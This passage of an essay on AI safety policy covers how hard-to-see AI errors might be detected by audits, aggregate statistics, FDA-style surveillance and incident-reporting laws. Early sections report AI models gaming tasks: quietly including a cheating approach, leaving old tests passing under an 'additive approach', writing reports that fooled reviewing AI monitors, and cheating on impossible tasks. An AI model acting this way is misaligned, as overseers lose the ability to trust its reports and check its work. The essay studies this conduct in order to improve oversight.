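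Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. The chance of serious visible misbehaviour is 80% if it is hard and 20% if it is easy. When no such misbehaviour appears, leaders can lower their estimate that alignment is hard from 50% to 20%. But if the difficulty mostly produces convincing mistakes, the chance of visible misbehaviour when alignment is hard might be only 30%. Seeing none should then lower their estimate only to 47%.

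In a comment on a LessWrong thread about AI misbehaviour, Dai makes a related distinction between two ways an AI system might fail to solve alignment. It might not try very hard because it cares more about appearing to succeed, or it might try hard and make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough. People can already see the first problem in everyday tasks, and Dai thinks it contributes to the public's dislike of AI. Dai suspects the second could be more serious because it is harder to recognise.

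If the two problems usually occur together, people could treat the visible one as a warning of the other. The most detailed evidence that they do comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post about AI systems that oversell their work. He describes months of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects. In one, he asked an AI system to merge several approaches to raising a score. One approach was cheating, and the system included it without clearly saying so. When he asked, it told him immediately.

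In another case, he told the AI to change how a program worked. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, so the old tests still passed. It called this an "additive approach". On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. A second AI system reviewing the work often caught the problem, but the first system's report sometimes fooled it, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

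Greenblatt found that these problems were worst on the tasks that were hardest to check. He suspects that visible cheating and misleading reports both come from training that rewards work for looking successful when the grader can't tell whether it is. If so, a model that visibly cheats is also more likely to make errors that people can't see.

Companies' own tests of their models, published in documents called system cards, also show a good deal of visible misbehaviour. Besides the results given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, Greenblatt reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks, even when clearly told not to. The tests differed, so the results can't be used to compare the models' honesty. All three models date from the first half of 2026.

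This evidence has two weaknesses. Greenblatt is one person describing his own unusual projects, and he says that people who work closely with an AI system on ordinary programming would see much less of this. He also reports only what he eventually noticed, so his account can't show how many errors he missed, or whether missed errors were more common in the models that cheated most.

The connection may also be temporary. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Companies have a commercial reason to fix it, because it makes their products less useful. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. If he is right, hidden errors will remain after the visible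 warnings have faded. He calls the resulting world "Slopolis", where even very capable AI systems do poor work that looks good.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at Anthropic, adds that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly. If so, the hardest part of the problem hasn't arrived, and people can learn little about it from the good behaviour of today's models.

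This matters for policy campaigns because a law justified only by visible misbehaviour may lose support once companies fix that misbehaviour. In the discussion of legible problems, Dai makes a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He thinks it focuses too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If someone announced a breakthrough on that problem, the institute's case for waiting would seem to fail, even if other serious problems remained.

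A law could instead require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Such a law wouldn't depend on anything going wrong first. But it would make the safety assessment even more important, and a mistaken assessment could satisfy the law as easily as a correct one.

### The case for automating alignment research

Jan Leike, who wrote *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful. He says that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might have produced agents that pursued their own goals and deceived people, and that it wasn't obvious in advance that developers could keep models aligned. Among early models trained this way, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often tampered with tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Models have improved since then, and Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his qualification: "Just because a problem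 is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

Joe Carlsmith hopes that people won't have to work out by themselves how to make a superintelligence safe. They could first build AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use those systems to work it out. He argues that building such systems can't be harder than making a superintelligence safe unaided, so if people could make a superintelligence safe without help, they could also build the systems. He thinks building them is probably much easier.

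Carlsmith would begin with research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, and use a huge amount of that work to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how well a model's behaviour on checkable tasks predicts its behaviour on other tasks. He also takes some comfort that companies need to evaluate AI work in every field, so many people will work on the same problem. But he warns that their solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

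Anthropic has begun to test this idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using supervision from only a weaker one. This is a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers.

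A second study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original behaviour and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if the model had deceived people in 40% of the test cases, the agents would have reduced this to 6% and the humans to 32%.

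The researchers also checked whether the fixes worked beyond the tests on which the agents had been trying to improve scores. The best fixes worked on tests the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it much less likely that the agents had only found a way to score well on the original tests.

These impressive results contradict the idea that AI systems can only produce slop when they work on alignment. However, Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because public benchmarks could already measure them. A benchmark for deception includes only the kinds of deception that its designers recognised. If the designers of every benchmark overlooked the same kind, the held-back tests would probably miss it too, just as ten papers can share one false assumption. The studies are strong evidence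 that agents can improve a measured score, but they provide much weaker evidence that agents can work out what to measure.

### Dividing effort between research and policy

These views lead to different priorities, though the people who hold them often disagree about how far to go.

| If the main danger is | Research should focus on | Policy should focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that leaders can't see | Making those problems easier to recognise | Delaying releases even when no visible problem remains |
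| Convincing but wrong alignment research | Better ways to evaluate research that no one can test directly | Independent checks on companies' safety assessments |
| Early AI systems that scheme | Control measures and ways to detect sabotage | Requiring companies to use those measures |
| Too little time to finish the work | Automating the research that people can already evaluate | Slowing the development of more capable systems |

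Dai goes furthest towards policy. He thinks humanity shouldn't be attempting to build superintelligence now, and that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise how risky it is to make decisions based on visible problems alone. But a government can't easily write a law about problems no one has identified, so in practice his view supports a general delay. That is politically much harder to achieve than a safety requirement.

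Greenblatt wants safety researchers to focus on making AI systems useful for conceptual work that is very hard to check. Companies will probably fix their systems' everyday carelessness anyway, and helping them do it sooner could speed up AI development. He thinks it is more promising to press companies to move some of their own staff from building more capable systems to making existing ones less sloppy.

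Research and stronger policy can also help each other. Carlsmith thinks automated research could produce evidence of danger that would help persuade governments to act, even if the research didn't solve the problem. Policy can give researchers more time, without which he says even excellent automated researchers might fail. Transformer reports Greenblatt's estimate that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety work. The estimate is a personal judgement that assumes both are necessary.

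The success of automated researchers may also change what people should work on. If agents can reduce a measured failure more effectively than human experts, an extra person working on the same failure adds little. That person could do more good by questioning the measurements or working on policy. The pessimists would recommend much the same move, but because they think progress on measured failures can create false confidence. The optimists and pessimists disagree more about how much delay to ask for.

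Some policies would be useful on either view and cost much less than a long delay. A regulator could require developers to name the assumptions behind each safety assessment and estimate the risk if each one were false. It could then pay an independent team to investigate the assumption that affected the result most. In the example of the ten papers, this would immediately draw attention to the 9% risk, which the developer could otherwise report as 0.002%. The team would still miss any assumption it shared with the developer, so it would help to include people from other fields and to rely as little as possible on the developer's AI models.

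Researchers can also test whether safety assessments go wrong in the way Bowkis and colleagues fear. The group proposes giving agents finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data. The agents would judge what the evidence showed, and researchers could compare their answers with what later turned out to be true. In another experiment, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. If the second team regularly found the errors, the case for relying on automated alignment research would be stronger. If it regularly approved the flawed collections, governments would have evidence of the danger before anyone had relied on such work to release a system.

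## Finding diffuse harm by monitoring in the aggregate

A harm that no one can see in a single case may still show up in statistics. In the earlier dental example, pooled records could reveal the extra failed fillings that no single dentist would notice. Drug regulators have used this approach, called aggregate surveillance, for decades because a drug's side effects can look like ordinary illness. Auditors, ecologists and economists have other methods that could also reveal AI errors, if someone keeps the right records.

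### Reporting ratios

Doctors and patients send drug regulators reports of problems they think a drug may have caused. Regulators receive too many reports to study one by one, so they look for drugs where an unusually large share of the reports describe the same problem. Reports of defects in AI work could be screened the same way.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about AI-produced work, of which 40 concern missing data, and 5,000 reports about other work, of which 100 do:

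reporting ratio = (40 / 1,000) / (100 / 5,000) = 2

Missing data is twice as common among the reports about AI work. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 4 reports out of 100 and 10 out of 500, the ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from about 0.6 to 6. Regulators therefore often use the lower end of the interval instead of the ratio and require a minimum number of reports, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains.

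The agency uses such a result only to decide whether to review the reports in more detail. The result isn't proof, partly because the ratio compares reports only with other reports and ignores how much work was done. If AI systems and people had each done a million analyses, there would be 40 reports of missing data in the AI work and 100 in the human work. The AI systems would have the higher ratio only because they produced so few defects of other kinds, which could easily happen if training had removed the obvious ones.

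Reports also depend on what people are looking for. If newspapers describe an AI system that dropped blood readings, more people will check for missing data and find it. The European Medicines Agency lists publicity about unfounded concerns as one reason reports of a problem can rise when the drug hasn't changed. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If another 1,000 people complain about the formatting of AI reports, missing data falls to 40 out of 2,000 complaints, and the ratio drops to 1.

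A regulator that screens many kinds of defect will get false alarms. If it checks 1,000 kinds, none of which is really more common in AI work, about 25 will still have an interval entirely above 1. False alarms are especially harmful when people publicise them. Fusaroli and colleagues, who wrote guidance on publishing such analyses, report that almost 75% of published drug studies of this type contain "spin", such as overstating what the result means.

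Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but hide small effects. If the advice made failed fillings 5% more common, the ratio would be 1.05, and it would take about 2,000 reports of failed fillings from dentists who used AI, instead of 40, to bring the bottom of the interval above 1.

A reporting ratio can sometimes reveal an error that no one has recognised, because a patient can report a failed filling without suspecting the software. But the report has to include whether the dentist used AI. A form limited to suspected AI errors would miss this case.

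### Random deep audits

Experts could instead pick pieces of accepted AI work at random and recheck each one as thoroughly as they can, whether or not anyone has complained. This kind of deep audit tests whether the work is right, unlike a comprehension audit, which tests whether people understand it.

Suppose auditors recheck 300 pieces of work and find no errors. If 1% of all the work were flawed, the chance of drawing 300 sound pieces would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if *n* audits find no errors, auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

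A flaw rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 flawed outputs in every million. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 audits that find no flaws. At two working days per audit, that is about 27 years of work for one expert.

The limit also applies only to errors that the auditors can detect. In the dental case, every piece of advice might follow the same mistaken rule. Auditors who also believed the rule would pass all 300 samples, even though the error rate was 100%.

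Repeating an audit years later with better methods can show what the original missed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposes doing this for audits of AI systems' misbehaviour. It expects newer tests to find more misbehaviour in old models than the original tests did, and sees support for this in Anthropic's published results.

The same approach should work for honest mistakes if auditors keep their samples. Suppose they find no errors in 300 analyses in 2026, and better-equipped auditors find 12 in the same analyses in 2029. The true error rate was then about 4% or more, above the original audit's upper limit of 1%. If later rounds find nothing new, few errors may remain, though EleutherAI warns that this can be hard to distinguish from auditing methods that have stopped improving. The later results would come too late for the people who relied on the 2026 work, but they would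 show how much to trust the audits of 2029.

### Two audits of the same work

Two audits done at the same time can give a quicker estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose two teams separately audit the same collection of AI work. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 60 errors, so it probably finds about half of all errors. Its 50 errors would then be half of the total:

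total errors ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together, the teams found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that errors the first team finds are no easier for the second team to find than any others. If both teams find the same errors easy, their lists overlap more and the estimate falls. With 40 errors in common, the estimated total would be 75, of which the teams would have found 70. If two copies of one AI model found the same 60 errors, the estimate would be 60, implying that they had missed none.

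The method therefore gives the most reassuring estimates when the auditors are most alike. This is a serious weakness when the auditors are AI models, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies share many of their errors. An error that neither team can detect doesn't affect the estimate. If the collection contained another 100 such errors, the true total would be 200, but the estimate would still be 100.

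Some mistakes make the estimate too high. If 10 entries on each list were false alarms that the other team didn't report, the lists would contain only 50 and 40 real errors, and the estimate would fall from 100 to about 67. The estimate would also be too high if one team specialised in code and the other in statistics, because their lists would overlap very little.

It helps if the teams have different evidence as well as different members. In the earlier drug trial example, one team could check the AI system's code and logs while the other retested a sample of the stored blood. The second team could find that the high readings were real even if everyone on both teams thought the rule for dropping them was sensible.

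### Early and late adopters

Researchers can also look for harm without judging any of the AI work. They need to know when each organisation started using an AI system and what happened to the people it served. In this invented example, some dental practices adopted the advice in 2026 and others waited until 2028.

| Fillings that failed within five years | Placed in 2024 | Placed in 2027 | Change |
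|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 2.0% | 2.3% | +0.3 points |
| Late adopters | 1.9% | 2.1% | +0.2 points |

Failures became more common everywhere, perhaps because patients were older or a new material was weaker. The late adopters' increase is an estimate of how much failures would have risen without the advice. Subtracting it leaves a rise of 0.1 percentage points that the advice may have caused. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

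The comparison works only if failure rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice. Practices that buy new software early might also be the first to try a new filling material. Researchers can check whether failure rates in the two groups moved together before 2026. They can also compare the groups on a problem that the advice couldn't affect, such as gum disease. If gum disease also rose faster among the early adopters' patients, something other than the advice was probably changing.

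Choosing the early practices at random would leave much less doubt about whether the groups were comparable. Researchers would still need at least as many fillings as in the earlier sample-size calculation, and would have to wait until the end of 2032 to count all the failures.

Once every practice has the system, there are no late adopters left. The developer could still give each new version to a random half of the practices for a few months before releasing it to the rest. This would reveal an error that was in only one version, but not one that was in both.

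To find an error that every version shares, dentists have to place some fillings without the advice. If they place a million fillings a month and 1% are done without it, this group will contain 160,000 fillings after 16 months. That would be enough to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, because the other 99% form such a large comparison group. This takes few resources, but if the advice helps most patients, withholding it from 1% of them harms some of those patients. Withholding it is easier to justify when no one yet knows whether it helps.

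### The FDA's Sentinel system

The United States already monitors drugs on a large scale. After the Vioxx case, Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search health records for signs of harm. The FDA says it began the project in 2008 and launched the full system, called Sentinel, in February 2016. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that by April 2024 the system covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing.

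Sentinel leaves these records with the insurers and healthcare organisations that hold them, which convert them into a common format. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends each organisation the same program. The organisation runs it and returns a summary, and the centre combines the summaries. The results contain no information that identifies patients, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. Companies that don't want to hand over their AI logs could use the same arrangement, though logs would be harder to convert to a common format because they contain so much free text.

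The FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. They contributed to four changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal. In another 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act.

One of the label changes began with a published report about an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking a beta-blocker, a type of drug mostly prescribed for heart problems. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It combined the results with other evidence and added a warning to the whole class of drugs. Sentinel helped measure the problem after a doctor had noticed it, but there may be no such initial report when an AI makes an error that no one can check.

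The FDA also uses Sentinel to look for unsuspected harms. A program called TreeScan compares a drug's users with other patients, or with themselves at other times, across a wide range of diagnoses. The FDA tried it on three drugs in 2022 and now uses it routinely. Most alerts have matched side effects already known from clinical trials. The FDA investigated alerts from two searches as possible new dangers, but closed both cases at the first stage.

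TreeScan therefore hasn't yet found an unknown danger, at least in Sentinel. This may be because drugs go through large trials before they go on sale, so the most common side effects are already known. Many AI systems go into use without a comparable trial, so a first search of their results might find more.

The Sentinel Operations Center also records why Sentinel's main database couldn't answer some of the FDA's questions, and its figures should interest anyone designing a similar system for AI. The figures exclude questions about harm to pregnancies and newborns, and there can be several reasons the database couldn't answer a given question.

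| Reason the database was not good enough | Safety questions affected, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| No detailed clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Medical codes could not identify the condition | 43 |
| Patients not followed for long enough | 25 |
| No record of medicines bought over the counter | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Missing outcomes and short follow-up were far more common problems in the records than too few patients, which was rare. Short follow-up mostly affected questions about cancer. AI monitoring would probably have similar gaps, because there would be millions of AI outputs to study but often no record of what they led to. Some AI use may also go unrecorded, as the use of over-the-counter medicines can. If an employee pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot and copies out the answer, the company may have no record that AI was involved.

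### Records of AI work and its defects

An AI equivalent of Sentinel would first need a record of which work AI produced. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that much work is partly human and partly AI, so companies may need software to track which parts AI produced. They cite a proposal by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, for a standard way to label code. No similar label is in common use for scientific analysis or business advice.

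Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research and how well people oversee it. One of them, called oversight effectiveness retrospectives, would track defects in AI-produced work. For a random selection of code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs, a company would record:

- whether a person reviewed the work, how, and how much AI helped with the review
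- what defects it contained and how serious they were
- whether someone found each defect during review, after review but before the work went into use, or later

The company would then report how many outputs had defects and how long each defect took to find, with separate figures for serious and minor defects. If defects became more common while review stayed the same, that would suggest the work needed more review.

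The average time to discovery is easy to misread because it includes only the defects that have been found. Suppose a company introduces 100 defects in January, finds 50 within a month, and finds 10 more by the end of the year. The average for those 60 will look short, even though the other 40 are still in use. An analyst who doesn't know about those 40 might conclude that review works well. The company can estimate how many are left by auditing a random sample of January's work again in December.

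Chan and colleagues say defect retrospectives would take more effort than any of their other measures for tracking oversight. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in complicated research, and existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. The results could also embarrass a company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments protect commercially sensitive data by collecting some of the other measures confidentially and perhaps publishing only industry totals. They don't list defect retrospectives among the best candidates for this, but the same arrangement would make companies more willing to share them.

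A company that knows its defect rate will affect its reputation could easily lower the reported rate by checking less carefully. It could also leave some AI work unlabelled, which would make AI and human work look more alike. Independent auditors who choose their own samples would make both harder to do. AI developers could pay fees to fund these audits, much as drug companies pay fees to the FDA under an agreement that includes the agency's commitment to maintain Sentinel.

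Public databases of AI incidents are the other main source of records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds most of its cases in news articles. This favours events with a date, a place and a victim. Journalists will write about a chatbot that encouraged someone to kill himself, but not about a dentist who replaced an ordinary filling. These databases also don't record how many people used an AI system without trouble, so no one can use them to calculate a failure rate. They could cover slow harm better if they also accepted audit results and statistical studies as entries.

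Even perfect records would not help with some kinds of work. Heart attacks, loan defaults and crashed programs are easy to count without judging the advice that came before them. An AI system's assessment of whether its successor is safe has no similar outcome to count, and a government that follows AI advice on economic policy gets only one outcome. Researchers could try to reproduce a random sample of AI-written studies and compare the success rate with that of human studies. This would catch careless work and lucky results, but not a mistaken assumption shared by the original study and the repeat.

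### Does slow harm count as an incident?

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could supply some of these records, depending on how they define an incident. The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of those considered here. Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms, including death and serious harm to someone's health. The harm doesn't have to be sudden or affect many people at once.

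Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission says the aims are to detect risks early and enable quick action. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

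| Law | What companies must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or stolen models; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | January 2026 |
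| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 |

In the earlier example, an AI system recommends a slightly excessive dose and causes 100 extra heart attacks a year among 100,000 patients. Each of these is a serious harm that the system caused at least indirectly, so the 100 cases seem to fit the EU's definition. But a company has to report an incident only once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Another 1,000 heart attacks would have happened anyway, so the chance that the system caused any given heart attack is 1 in 11. A company that hears about a single patient could plausibly decide that it has nothing to report.

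A large study might show beyond reasonable doubt that the system had caused about 100 heart attacks, but not which ones. It isn't clear whether the company would then have to report one incident, 1,100 or none. The definition's wording could allow statistical evidence, but no regulator or court has yet had to apply it to a case like this.

The Commission's draft guidance on reporting helps a little. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, an incident or malfunction may include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. But if a system has recommended the wrong dose since its first day, there is no drop in accuracy to report.

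Under the EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, developers have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These deadlines make sense when a company learns of a particular injury on a particular day. For slow harm, the deadline could be counted from the day a study is finished, but a company that never does the study would never have a deadline.

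Article 72 may be more useful for this reason. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. If a provider of dosing software collected patients' outcomes and compared them with those of similar patients elsewhere, it could find the extra heart attacks. But the article doesn't require a comparison group. Most AI-written research and ordinary software also isn't high-risk under the Act, so neither duty applies to it.

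The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is better suited to slow harm. It covers much medical software, and requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of some problems, even when no single case is serious. Manufacturers also have to specify in advance how they will detect an increase. They have to report one only if it could significantly change the balance between a device's benefits and risks, so a rise in failed fillings from 2.0% to 2.1% might not qualify. Still, the regulation shows that legislators can require companies to report trends.

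The American laws are much narrower. California's law covers the most powerful AI models, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". Separate heart attacks in different towns would not count, even if there were 10,000 of them. The law's other categories cover loss of control, stolen models and deception, none of which includes an honest mistake in advice. New York's law, which has a similar definition, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

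Legislators had good reasons for this choice. A company can recognise a single large disaster without a study, and a duty to report every statistical irregularity would overwhelm regulators with false alarms. Both laws also address catastrophes, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to prevent harms as small as worn fillings. But a company can comply fully with either law without ever looking for slow harm.

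### Thresholds agreed in advance

A regulator could try to reproduce some of the pressure that a dramatic event creates by deciding in advance what result would require action. For example, before a dental system goes on sale, the regulator could publish a rule with three stages:

1. Every three months, an independent team compares failed fillings with and without the advice. If failures are higher by more than chance can explain, the developer must preserve its logs and investigate within 60 days.
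2. If a second team finds the same result with different data, the developer must tell dentists and start a randomised comparison.
3. If that comparison confirms the harm, the developer must correct the advice and publish the result.

The advantage of agreeing on this early is that nobody yet knows who will lose by it. Once a study has found a 5% rise, the developer has an incentive to argue that 5% is too small to matter or that the comparison was unfair. Merck spent four years in such arguments over Vioxx. The European Medicines Agency recommends that drug regulators specify and test their decision rules beforehand as far as possible, though these rules lead to further review, not directly to a penalty.

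The rule has to allow for repeated checks. A single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no harm. If researchers repeat the test ten times as data accumulates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The FDA has added such methods to Sentinel and demonstrated them on COVID-19 drugs, so an AI regulator wouldn't have to invent them.

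AI companies have published a good deal of data about their own automation, but no rules for when that data should lead them to act. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its figures on AI-led research would trigger limits. They make the same criticism of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, which arrive late and don't specify when a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues' own comprehension audits do include a stopping point, since a failed audit blocks a release, but they measure what people understand rather than how many errors reach users.

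Choosing the number is difficult. If it is too low, developers will spend time on false alarms and politicians will learn to ignore the warnings, and if it is too high, real harm may continue for years. Regulators may also measure the wrong thing. In a survey of AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. That researcher was talking about runaway AI research, but the same is true of ordinary harm, since a dental system could meet a limit on reported failures by discouraging patients from reporting them. Regulators can reduce this problem by adding random audits and by searching many outcomes at once, as the FDA does with TreeScan.

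A threshold could probably prompt action without an event when an agency already has the power to act, as the EPA did with leaded petrol. It is less likely to prompt a legislature to act, because legislators can ignore a number in a report with few consequences.

That is a reason to write thresholds into law while politicians are paying attention to AI for other purposes. Australia's planned AI bill, for example, could give the country's new regulator power to collect outcome data, set thresholds for slow harm and order corrections when a system crosses one. The regulator could then act on a bad result without waiting for parliament to pass another law.
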